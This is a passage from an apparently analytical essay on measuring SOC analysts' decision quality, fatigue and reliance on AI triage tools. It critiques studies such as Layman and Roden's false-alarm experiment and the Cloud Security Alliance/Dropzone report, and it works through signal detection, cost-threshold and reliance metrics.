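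To find out whether AI changes the fall, researchers can extend the mixed-effects model used for comparing groups. The log-odds of a correct decision become

a + b × hours + c × AI + d × (hours × AI) + (analyst) + (alert)

A positive d means that decision quality declines less over time with the AI than without it. If c is large but d is zero, the AI helps equally from start to finish and does not reduce fatigue. Analysts with an AI may also handle more alerts per hour, so the analysis is worth repeating using the number of alerts handled instead of hours.

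### Layman and Roden's false alarm experiment

Layman and Roden tested directly whether more false alarms make people worse at triage. They used the Cry Wolf platform and its "impossible travel" alerts, and analysed the decisions of 51 people, most of them students. Each person judged 50 alerts. For 25 people, half the alerts were false alarms (25 of 50), and for the other 26 people, 86% were (43 of 50). Nobody knew the rate in advance or learned whether a decision was right. The medians were:

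| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83% | 86% |
| Precision | 80% | 33% |
| Share of alerts judged correctly | 74% | 76% |
| Minutes to finish | 13.4 | 18.8 |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in recall was not. Mean recall differed in the opposite direction from median recall (78% against 69%). With only seven attacks per person in the second group, each miss lowered a person's recall by 14 points, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect.

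Layman and Roden's abstract describes precision as 47% lower, meaning 47 percentage points. Most of that gap would have appeared even if the two groups were equally good at the task. An analyst who catches 80% of attacks and wrongly escalates 25% of harmless alerts would escalate 20 attacks and about 6 false alarms from the first set, for a precision of 76%. From the second set, the same analyst would escalate 5 or 6 attacks and about 11 false alarms, for a precision of 34%. Those figures are close to the published ones, and the nearly equal shares of correct decisions also suggest that the groups performed similarly. A SOC still has to handle the extra escalations, but they are not evidence that analysts became careless.

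The recall figures depend on a change in scoring. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden's master's thesis (2019), reports the same experiment. In the thesis, the second group's queue contained two attacks and 48 false alarms, and the group's mean recall was 98%. The later paper counts seven attacks in that queue and gives a mean recall of 69%. Five alerts apparently changed from false alarms to attacks between the two reports, and the two means imply that participants escalated those five only about 57% of the time. Some of the five may also have been in the other group's queue, which would put that queue's real false alarm rate below 50%.

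The thesis also weakens the finding on time. Roden accidentally put all 20 students from one class into the 50% group. Most of the people who volunteered individually were in the group with more false alarms, and these volunteers took 23.6 minutes on average, compared with 16.7 for everyone. Roden suspected that some of the students had rushed to collect their course credit, so the slower group may have contained more conscientious people.

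Participants showed little sign of having learned to ignore alerts. That would have led them to escalate fewer alerts, but one participant in the second group admitted to escalating doubtful ones to avoid missing a threat. Participants worked for less than 20 minutes and received no feedback, so they had little chance to learn that most alerts were false. The two groups also gave similar NASA-TLX ratings.

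Decisions became faster as the session went on. Layman and Roden suggest that participants either learned the task or grew tired. Each participant saw the alerts in random order, so comparing accuracy on early and late alerts could help distinguish these explanations. Steady accuracy would suggest learning, while more errors on later alerts would suggest fatigue.

### When attacks are rare

Sawyer and Hancock's phishing email research, mentioned earlier, gives stronger evidence of harm at very low base rates. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the share of malicious emails, so each tenfold drop in that share lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. With invented numbers, for example, if people found 90% of the malicious emails when these made up 10% of the total, and each tenfold drop reduced detection by 10 points, they would find 80% at a share of 1% and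 60% at 0.01%. Extending the trend to shares that low would need data to support it.

Those participants were slowest when malicious emails were rarest, so haste doesn't explain the misses. A workload questionnaire would not have revealed the problem, because they reported about the same workload at every rate of malicious emails.

Roden notes that this decline matches findings in other fields, and cites Mitroff and Biggs (2014) on the "ultra-rare-item effect" in visual search. Visual search means looking for a target among other things, as when a screener looks for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. Triage is similar when the evidence is already on the screen, but less so when an analyst must decide which logs to query, so the effect may not be the same size in triage.

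Roden drew the opposite conclusion from his results. He argued that people who see mostly harmless activity learn what normal looks like, so a real attack stands out. This is plausible for some attacks, but his evidence was the 98% recall on two attacks, one of which he had designed to be obvious. An attack that resembles the nightly backups would be a fairer test.

Layman and Roden point out that Sawyer and Hancock saw their effect only when 99% of the emails were harmless. The higher rate in Layman and Roden's own study was 86%, so the two results may not conflict. The queue that Yang and colleagues measured had a far lower share of attacks than either study, about 0.01%. A study of rare targets therefore needs at least one condition with 1% attacks or fewer.

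### The Cloud Security Alliance and Dropzone AI study

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, claims to have measured the effect of AI on fatigue itself. Its *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compares people who investigated alerts with and without an AI product from Dropzone AI.

The study ran in July and August 2025, and CSA published it that October. According to the press release from Cloud Security Alliance (2025), the researchers randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to the two groups. Everyone investigated two alerts, one about access to an Amazon S3 storage bucket and one about failed logins to Microsoft Entra, a service that manages user accounts. The group without Dropzone used the standard tools, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel. Dropzone AI describes both tasks as Tier 2 investigations of alerts that had already passed triage, so the study doesn't cover the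 first decision on an alert.

Accuracy meant correctly judging whether the alert needed further action. For completeness, CSA compared each answer with seven steps that experts had taken in model answers, and gave no partial credit. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), a blog post about the study, gives these results:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, S3 alert | 97% | 68% |
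| Accuracy, Entra alert | 85% | 63% |
| Completeness, first to second alert | −16% | −29% |
| Words per investigation step, first to second alert | +7% | −27% |
| Words in the conclusion, first to second alert | −14% | −20% |

The group with AI was also 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other. The accuracy gains are 29 and 22 percentage points, though the press release gives them in the reverse order. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* reports accuracy of 86% and 81% for the people without AI, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. The figures in CSA's blog post are probably the intended ones, because they fit its headline range of 22 to 29 points.

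The Cloud Security Alliance interprets the smaller drop in completeness as resistance to fatigue, but the S3 and Entra alerts were different tasks. If everyone did the S3 alert first, a drop could mean that people were tired, had lost interest, or found the expected steps for the Entra alert harder to identify. The blog post and press release both describe a single first and second scenario, and neither mentions varying the order. If half the participants had started with Entra, the researchers could have compared results for the same alert when it came first and when it came second.

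A harder second alert would lower completeness in both groups, so difficulty alone can't explain why one group dropped further. It could explain the difference if the AI was especially useful on the Entra alert, for example by collecting login records that people found tedious to search. The group with AI had also finished the first alert sooner, so it had done less work when the second began. If that explains the difference, the AI's benefit would come from saving time.

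Accuracy showed a different pattern from completeness, falling by 12 points with AI and by 5 points without it. By the survey's measure, decision quality fell more in the group that CSA considers more resistant to fatigue. I would not conclude that the AI tired people out, since the change of task also affects accuracy.

Word counts are even harder to interpret, because analysts can paste the AI's text into a report instead of typing their own. A 7% rise may show only that the second draft was longer. Analysts at the university SOC sometimes kept the AI's text while disagreeing with its verdict, so keeping text doesn't always signal agreement. The completeness score has the same weakness, because an AI draft that lists all seven steps earns full marks even if nobody checked them. Notes can also get shorter with practice, and the Cloud Security Alliance accepts that shorter notes aren't always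 bad. Planting an error in the second draft would have tested more directly how carefully analysts checked it.

Two investigations are a small fraction of a shift. Participants did not face a long queue of false alarms, so the study could not detect whether people learn to ignore alerts or how the rarity of attacks affects them. Virtualization Review reports that confidence and perceived difficulty were similar in both groups. These results give no sign that the people without AI felt more worn down.

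Dropzone AI had a commercial interest in the result. The press release presents the report as the work of both organisations. According to the same release, Dropzone is a corporate member of CSA that supports the project but has no influence on the content, and CSA's analysts handled the data. Dropzone calls the study independent, which is too strong a description of a test of its own product that it supported. This doesn't make the accuracy figures wrong, but another team should repeat the study, with the order varied and more than two alerts, before a SOC relies on the claim about fatigue.

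### How AI could reduce fatigue or add to it

A filter that removes false alarms should ease all three problems for the analysts who work the remaining queue. They have fewer alerts to read and fewer reasons to distrust the rules, and a larger share of the alerts they read are real attacks, which keeps them in practice. But someone also has to check what the filter removed, and that job gets harder as the filter improves.

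Suppose a queue of 1,000 alerts contains 10 attacks, and a filter removes 90% of the harmless alerts along with one attack. Analysts now face 108 alerts, of which 9 are attacks, so the share of attacks rises from 1% to about 8%. Anyone who audits the 892 removed alerts is looking for a single attack, a rate of about 0.1%. A study that tests only the analysts working the shorter queue will measure the filter's benefit but miss the harder search it leaves for the auditor.

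When an assistant investigates every alert, the analyst spends long stretches passively checking its work, which may be more tiring than searching the logs. As the model improves, its mistakes become rarer, so the rare-target problem applies to them too. If the assistant raises many false alarms, analysts may learn to disregard it as they would a noisy rule.

The balance probably depends on how a SOC divides the work, and a short trial can't determine it. Researchers would have to place known attacks both in the queue and among the alerts that the AI recommends closing, then track analysts' recall on each group for several hours. Rotating analysts between triage and auditing would also show whether an hour of auditing makes them worse at triage in the next hour.

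## Measuring decision quality

An analyst's recall may fall during a shift because they have become worse at recognising attacks, or because they want stronger evidence before escalating anything. Precision and recall can't show which explanation is correct. Practice can improve recognition, but a manager may be able to change how much evidence analysts demand just by telling them how serious a missed attack is.

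### What precision and recall hide

Researchers calculate both measures from the analyst's final decision, after any AI advice, because that is the decision the SOC acts on. Suppose a queue of 1,000 alerts contains 100 attacks, and analysts triage it with and without an AI:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks escalated | 90 | 80 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 180 | 90 |
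| Recall | 90% | 80% |
| Precision | 33% | 47% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 89% |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Precision, accuracy and F1 all improve, even though analysts miss twice as many attacks. Recall reflects the additional misses, but an analyst could reach 100% recall by escalating every alert.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory assumes that each alert arouses some degree of suspicion in the analyst. Attacks usually arouse more suspicion than harmless alerts, but the levels overlap. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a laboratory task built on this model. Participants inspected pictures of products and used the length of a bar to decide which ones to reject as faulty. The researchers sampled the lengths from two normal distributions, one for intact products and one for faulty ones. Because the lengths overlapped, participants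 could not judge every product correctly and could only choose the length at which to start rejecting.

Discriminability, d', is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point at which the analyst starts to say "malicious", measured from midway between the centres. Both are calculated from the observed hit rate and false alarm rate. The hit rate is the same as recall, and the false alarm rate here is the share of harmless alerts that the analyst escalates.

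d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

In the example, analysts without the AI have a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 20%, so d' = 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12 and c = −½ × (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. With the AI, the rates are 80% and 10%, so d' = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 and c = +0.22. Because d' is unchanged, the analysts are no better at telling attacks from harmless alerts. The higher c shows that they have become more reluctant to escalate, which results in 90 fewer false alarms but 10 more missed attacks. The SOC might have achieved the same by asking them to escalate less.

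A positive c means reluctance to escalate only if a "hit" is defined as a correctly escalated attack. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* notes that some face-matching studies count a correct match as a hit and others count a correct mismatch, which reverses the sign of c.

In the hypothetical six-hour shift from the discussion of alert fatigue, the analyst's hit rate fell from 90% to 40% and the false alarm rate from 20% to 2%. By the same formulas, d' fell only from 2.12 to 1.80, while c rose from −0.22 to 1.15, so most of the extra misses came from the change in criterion.

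### Problems in calculating d'

An analyst who catches every attack has a hit rate of 100%, which makes z infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can identify AI teammates, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of targets, and likewise adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of non-targets. With this correction, an analyst who makes no mistakes on 5 attacks and 20 harmless alerts has a d' of 3.36. The face-matching study's correction, which replaces 100% with (n − 0.5) ÷ n and 0% with 0.5 ÷ n, gives 3.24. A perfect score on ten times as many alerts would give 5.14 by the first method, so researchers have to use equally long test sets in every condition.

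In the teammate study, people could also answer "not sure", and the researchers excluded those answers when calculating d'. That would be a poor choice for triage if unsure analysts normally pass the alert to Tier 2, because the SOC then treats a "not sure" answer as an escalation.

Analysts with the same skill can also have very different criteria. In *The Geometry of Suspicion*, people judging phishing emails had similar d' values but widely varying criteria. Researchers should therefore calculate d' for each analyst before averaging. If one analyst has hit and false-alarm rates of 90% and 20% and another has 80% and 10%, each has a d' of 2.12, but pooling their decisions gives rates of 85% and 15% and a d' of 2.07. The error grows as their criteria move further apart.

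The formula for d' also assumes that suspicion varies as much among attacks as among harmless alerts. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* tested this by asking airport screeners to flag bags more readily than usual. Only the criterion should have moved, but d' fell. A related measure, d_a, which allows the two distributions to have different widths, did not change significantly. With *s* as the ratio of the two widths (harmless to attack), its formula is:

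d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)) × [z(hit rate) − *s* × z(false alarm rate)]

An *s* of 0.6 fitted the baggage data. If the same ratio held in the triage example, d_a would fall from 2.17 without the AI to 1.95 with it, so the AI would have made analysts slightly worse at recognising attacks. To estimate *s* for their own alerts, researchers can ask analysts to rate suspicion on a scale such as 1 to 6, then calculate the hit and false alarm rates at each possible cut-off.

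When analysts have an AI, an overall d' also combines decisions where the AI was right with decisions where it was wrong. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that d' was highest when the computer aid was correct, lower when there was no aid, and lowest when the aid was incorrect. A test set with few AI errors will therefore inflate the overall d', so researchers should report d' separately for the two kinds of decision.

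### Putting a price on errors

Whether a change of criterion is an improvement depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is an attack, C_FN the cost of a missed attack and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Closing the alert has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN

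which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert whose probability of being harmful is above 1 ÷ 11, or 0.091. That includes an alert that is 90% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule and gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

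The simple formula assigns no cost to correct decisions, but Tier 2 has to investigate every escalated alert, including real attacks. If every escalation costs 1 and a miss costs 10, the threshold becomes 1 ÷ 10, or 0.10. The change is small here, but Elkan shows that cost tables easily become inconsistent. In the cost table for a well-known German credit dataset, refusing a good borrower costs a bank 1 and refusing a bad one costs nothing, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal.

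Costs can also vary by alert. In Elkan's banking example, the loss from approving a fraudulent payment depends on the amount. A SOC could set a higher cost for a missed attack on the server that holds everyone's passwords. If that cost were 100 times the cost of a false alarm, the threshold for that server would be about 1%.

To compare two conditions, researchers can add up the errors as a cost-weighted loss:

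loss = C_FN × missed attacks + C_FP × false alarms

With a cost ratio of ten, the loss in the example is 280 without the AI and 290 with it. The AI reduces the loss only if a miss costs less than nine times as much as a false alarm. If attacks made up 1% of the queue instead of 10%, and analysts kept the same hit and false alarm rates, this break-even ratio would be 99. Few SOCs know the true cost of a missed attack, so reporting the break-even ratio is more useful than reporting a single loss. In the test in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the LLM closed about 44 of 49 harmless alerts, but 12 to 17 fewer attacks were detected. Its filtering is worthwhile only if the cost ratio is below about three or four, and hardly any SOC would accept a ratio that low.

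Having analysts review more alerts can produce worse results overall when a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who judge alerts correctly 90% of the time. When they review all alerts instead of 12% of them, the false alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because analysts wrongly close some attacks. If a missed attack counts ten times as much as a false alarm, full review is better only when attacks make up less than about 12% of alerts. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured analysts behaving this way.

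Some benchmarks use an F score to account for how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. *SIR-Bench* (2026) combines recall with the share of harmless alerts correctly dismissed, and gives recall more weight by setting the parameter β to 3. It estimates that Tier 2 analysts catch 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of harmless alerts, for a score of about 0.86. *SIR-Bench* uses the dismissal rate in place of precision, but with one attack in 10,000 alerts, precision at the middle of those ranges would be only about 0.035%.

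### A simulation of the cost threshold

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the 0.091 threshold in the simulation they ran in place of their planned study of analysts. They treated 82,332 records of network traffic from a public dataset, UNSW-NB15, as alerts. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, gave each one a score. Each of the three interfaces became a fixed rule for turning scores into decisions. The first three rows below are their results, and the last follows from the number of harmless records:

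| Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate if the raw score is at least 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Escalate if the raw score is at least 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Escalate if the calibrated score is at least 0.091, or uncertainty is high | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |
| Escalate everything | 0 | 37,000 | 37,000 |

Calibration adjusts the scores so that, for instance, about 20% of alerts with a score of 0.2 are attacks. The loss fell by 93% when calibration, the cost threshold and the uncertainty rule replaced the plain cut-off of 0.5, with the same random forest. Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that how an interface presents a model's confidence can matter as much as the model.

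No analysts took part, so the simulation can't support a claim about interfaces. It assumes that people shown raw confidence would escalate only above 0.7, and that people given a recommendation would always follow it. The uncertainty rule had no effect because it applies to alerts with calibrated scores between 0.45 and 0.55, all of which were already escalated under the cost threshold.

The starting point was also unusually poor. The random forest with a cut-off of 0.5 was right only 52% of the time. Calling every record an attack would have been right 55% of the time, since Zoghi and Serpen (2022), in *Ensemble Classifier Design Tuned to Dataset Characteristics for Network Intrusion Detection*, count 37,000 harmless records in this test set and the rest are attacks. They report nearly 93% accuracy for a random forest on the same dataset, using different features. Escalating every record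 would have cut the loss to 37,000 without any model. The simulation's other model, a logistic regression, did worse than that even with the new rule, with a loss of 43,256.

The model's scores appear to rank alerts incorrectly. Lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 109 more attacks and adds 4,353 false alarms. The new rule catches another 27,323 attacks and adds only 5,973 false alarms. The calibration method keeps alerts in the same order, so alerts the model scored below 0.5 were far more likely to be attacks than those it scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Much of the saving may come from working around this fault, and a SOC whose model ranks alerts better should expect a smaller saving.

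The share of attacks matters even more for anyone who wants to use the threshold. UNSW, the Australian university that created the dataset, describes the attacks as synthetic, and they make up only 13% of the full collection. In the test set, the new rule escalates 77% of all alerts, including 49% of the harmless ones. In a queue with 10 attacks in 100,000 alerts, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 49,000 false alarms. At the same cost ratio, closing every alert without escalating any would have a loss of only 100.

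The threshold formula remains correct at any base rate, but the probabilities have to be correct for the queue in which analysts use them. Elkan gives a method for adjusting them, which is easiest to write in odds, meaning *p* ÷ (1 − *p*):

new odds for the alert = old odds for the alert × (odds of an attack in the new queue ÷ odds in the old one)

This assumes that attacks and harmless alerts each look the same in both queues, and only their proportions differ. An alert with a 99% probability of being an attack in the test set would have a probability of about 0.8% in the queue where attacks are rarer, well below the threshold. Only alerts above 99.9% in the test set would still exceed it. The threshold sends on about half the queue without the adjustment, and perhaps very few alerts with it.

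A SOC that is alarmed by how few alerts get escalated probably considers a miss far more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. It can infer the ratio from its analysts' current habits. If they keep investigating alerts from a rule that is right once in a hundred times, they are acting as if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

An analyst can correctly close a harmless alert for a bad reason, and may later close an alert about a real attack for the same reason. Graders would miss this if they checked only the verdict, so they can also check which investigation steps the analyst took, whether the cited evidence exists and supports the verdict, and whether the stated cause of the alert is the true one.

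In April 2025, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese asked 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking region to triage six past cases from their own network (*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 2026). Four cases were false alarms and two were real threats. The six cases contained 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events in total. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools, but no AI. They classified each case as a true or false alarm and explained the choice in their own words.

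They chose correctly in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but gave a correct explanation in only 22 of those 60. (The paper's breakdown by case adds up to 23.)

| Case | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Correct explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted developer traffic | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server (real) | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | 9 | 2 |
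| Retransmitted Wi-Fi traffic | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script (real) | 10 | 4 |

The gap is clearest in the developer traffic. Eleven analysts recognised the false alarm, but only one identified the cause, writing "developer test". Another wrote "download Ubuntu", which described the activity, but this SOC normally treats such downloads as suspicious, so the same reasoning could lead an analyst to miss an attack elsewhere.

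Moosmann and colleagues conclude that intuition guided the correct verdicts. That is possible, but they also acknowledge that analysts may have known the reason and explained it badly because they had little practice at writing explanations. Most analysts said they had too little time. The coders also read the explanations that came with wrong verdicts and found none valid. The study covers one SOC and only six cases, so 37% is not a general estimate of how often analysts understand their correct decisions.

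Analysts often said that information was missing when nearly all of it was in the logs or the device register. An AI that gathered it could plausibly improve both verdicts and explanations. But in a trial of such an AI, graders might be scoring text that the AI wrote, which is also a weakness of the completeness scores in the Cloud Security Alliance study. One solution is to hide the AI's draft after each decision and ask the analyst to state the main reason for the decision in a sentence or two. Graders should score those answers without knowing which analysts had the AI.

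Scoring analysts against a checklist of steps can underrate experienced ones. An experienced analyst may recognise a vulnerability scanner from its address and correctly skip five of seven steps. A fairer checklist separates the steps that the verdict depends on from those that only make a report thorough.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

Analysts who know when they are unsure can ask for help or escalate. Researchers can test whether analysts know this by asking for a probability with every verdict. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of 60 decisions and gets 48 right (80%), and is 60% sure of 40 others and gets 26 right (65%). The analyst is overconfident by 10 points on the first group and underconfident by 5 on the second, so the average calibration error, weighted by the number of decisions, is 8 points. Chowdhury and Tanvir planned to collect confidence on a scale of 1 to 5, which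 is less useful because nobody can say how often a "4" should be right.

An analyst who is right 83% of the time and reports 83% confidence in every decision is perfectly calibrated, but those ratings don't show which decisions to review. A second measure, the AUC, shows how well confidence ratings separate correct decisions from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the ratings separate them no better than chance.

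AUC can also measure how well an AI's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. In an experiment with 110 people, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) kept an AI's accuracy at 66% and varied this AUC. People reached 67% accuracy when the AUC was 0.5 and 78% when it was 0.99. A trial that reports only the AI's accuracy could therefore miss an important difference between two products.

When attacks are rare, researchers should calculate both measures separately for attacks and harmless alerts. Otherwise, an analyst who confidently closes every alert will look almost perfectly calibrated.

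Moosmann and colleagues found that confident analysts did not necessarily explain their decisions well. One analyst who finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence was among the three weakest. But the published ratings describe analysts' confidence in their general ability, so we can't tell from them whether any analyst knew which of their six verdicts were wrong.

### When the ground truth is uncertain

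All these measures depend on the labels. In the same case study, the main table lists the Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, but a footnote describes it as a true alarm from a machine that should never have produced this traffic. If the footnote is right, the nine analysts marked correct were wrong, the other three were right, and overall accuracy would fall from 83% to 75%.

Label errors distort measurements most when attacks are rare. Suppose 10,000 alerts contain 10 attacks, and experts label all 10 correctly but mistake 0.1% of the harmless alerts for attacks. Twenty alerts are then labelled as attacks, and an analyst who judges every alert perfectly has a measured recall of 50%. Researchers can prevent much of this distortion by having a second group of experts recheck every alert labelled as an attack.

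A panel of three or more independent experts is safer than one expert, but simple agreement can make it look more reliable than it is. If two experts each call 5% of alerts malicious and agree on 95% of all alerts, they agree on only a third of the alerts that either of them called malicious. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

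Chance agreement here is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, and κ is 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The three coders in the SOC case study agreed on 82% of their codes for analysts' answers, but that percentage is hard to judge without a chance-corrected figure.

Disagreement can also come from unequal knowledge. A coder with no direct contact with the SOC rejected "developer test" as too vague, while the coder with access to the SOC's own information accepted it. A panel therefore needs someone who knows the network, preferably not the person who originally closed the alert. Some alerts will remain disputed because the logs don't contain enough evidence. Researchers can report results with and without these alerts, or give partial credit. If two of three experts call an alert malicious, an analyst who escalates it earns two-thirds of a point.

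Many datasets take their labels from old tickets, which analysts may have closed at the end of a long shift. Suppose 1,000 alerts contain 20 attacks, and tired analysts mistakenly closed 8 of them as harmless. An AI that catches 18 of the 20, including 7 of those 8, will appear to have caught 11 of 12 attacks and raised 7 false alarms, even though all 7 were real attacks. To check the labels, rested experts can relabel random samples of alerts from early and late in the shift. A higher error rate in the late sample would be a reason to distrust the rest of the labels.

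Labels are most misleading when the labellers have seen the verdicts of the AI under test. Suppose the AI catches 90 of 100 attacks, and labellers who see its verdicts notice only 4 of the 10 it missed. Only 94 attacks are then labelled as attacks, so the AI's measured recall is 96% instead of 90%. The other six are labelled harmless. An analyst who works without the AI and correctly escalates those six is scored as making six false positives, while an analyst who follows the AI and closes them is scored as making six correct decisions.

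Blind labelling prevents this. If there are too many alerts to relabel, the experts can relabel every alert on which the AI and the original labels disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, they would not find attacks that both the AI and the original labels missed. With a 5% sample, each such attack they find represents about 20 in the full set, so the estimate will be rough unless the sample is large.

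## Measuring trust and reliance

An analyst who makes the right decision may have checked the AI's verdict or accepted it without checking it. Both analysts get the same score for decision quality until the AI makes a mistake. Researchers can ask analysts how much they trust the AI or record what analysts do when it is right and when it is wrong, but the two methods often give different results.

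### Trust as an attitude

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, whereas reliance is behaviour. An analyst may distrust an AI and follow it anyway because the queue is long, or trust it and still check every verdict. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings don't necessarily show whether people follow the AI in the right cases.

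Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive, such as "The system is reliable". To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12. Some statements fit triage badly. Analysts may read "The system provides security" as a question about what the product is for, and their rating for "I am familiar with the system" will probably rise with use, whatever they think of its verdicts.

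It also helps to ask analysts a question with a checkable answer, such as how many of 100 attacks the AI would catch. An analyst who answers 95 when the AI catches 80 overestimates it. The question still measures only a belief, which the analyst may not act on.

Analysts' confidence in their own checking is also hard to interpret. Swimlane, a security automation vendor, surveyed 500 security professionals and leaders at US and UK organisations that use AI. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 92% were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, but the survey did not test whether they could. People can't count the errors they have overlooked, so an analyst who misses half of the AI's mistakes may remember only the half they caught. In Bono's trial, professional analysts missed far more attacks when the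 AI had wrongly labelled them harmless.

In the same survey, 48% said they would rely on their own judgement if a recommendation conflicted with the evidence or could disrupt the business. The rest might ask a colleague rather than follow the AI. To show what either group does in practice, a test would have to include wrong AI verdicts.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. The ratings therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, which is too little to predict what a particular analyst will do.

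### Following and rejecting the AI

Measuring reliance starts with a count of four outcomes:

| | Analyst follows the AI | Analyst rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Each kind of mistake has its own rate:

over-reliance rate = wrong verdicts followed ÷ all wrong verdicts

under-reliance rate = right verdicts rejected ÷ all right verdicts

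The agreement rate that vendors like to report combines the two cells on the left, so it can't distinguish a careful analyst from a careless one. Suppose two analysts each see 100 verdicts, of which 90 are right:

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts followed (of 90) | 85 | 76 |
| Wrong verdicts followed (of 10) | 1 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 86% | 86% |
| Under-reliance rate | 6% | 16% |
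| Over-reliance rate | 10% | 100% |
| Correct decisions | 94% | 76% |

How often an analyst agrees with the AI also depends on the AI's accuracy, even when the analyst's behaviour stays the same. For example, an analyst who follows 95% of the AI's correct verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones agrees with it 89.5% of the time if it is right in 90% of cases, and 94.5% of the time if it is right in 99%.

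In triage, researchers should also report over-reliance separately for wrong "harmless" verdicts, which lead to missed attacks, and wrong "malicious" ones, which lead to false alarms. An analyst who rejects every wrong "malicious" verdict and accepts every wrong "harmless" one could have an over-reliance rate of 50% and miss every attack that the AI misses.

These counts cover errors of commission, in which an analyst acts on wrong advice, but not errors of omission, such as never opening an alert about a real attack because the AI ranked it low. To count errors of omission, researchers have to place known attacks far down the ranking and see whether analysts reach them.

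### Deciding before and after the AI's verdict

An analyst who follows a wrong AI verdict might have made the same mistake alone. To find out, researchers can have analysts decide both before and after seeing the AI's verdict. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 for this design. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the AI's right answer after starting with a wrong one. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person keeps a right answer after the AI gives a wrong one.

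Suppose an analyst judges 200 alerts this way:

| AI's verdict | Analyst's first decision | Alerts | Final decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | 140 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 174 |

Relative AI reliance is 18 ÷ 30, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. The analyst alone was right on 160 alerts, the AI alone on 170, and the two together on 174. By the simpler measure, the analyst followed 14 of the AI's 30 wrong verdicts, an over-reliance rate of 47%. But in 10 of those 14 cases the analyst had already made the same mistake, so the AI's advice changed only four decisions from right to wrong.

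Both measures exclude the 150 alerts on which the analyst and the AI agreed at first, so a study needs many more alerts than it can use. Comparing analysts is also difficult, because a skilled analyst makes fewer mistakes in the first round, and those that remain may be on the hardest alerts, where it is least clear whether the AI is right.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two simpler measures. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. For answers on a continuous scale, the weight of advice shows how far they move towards it:

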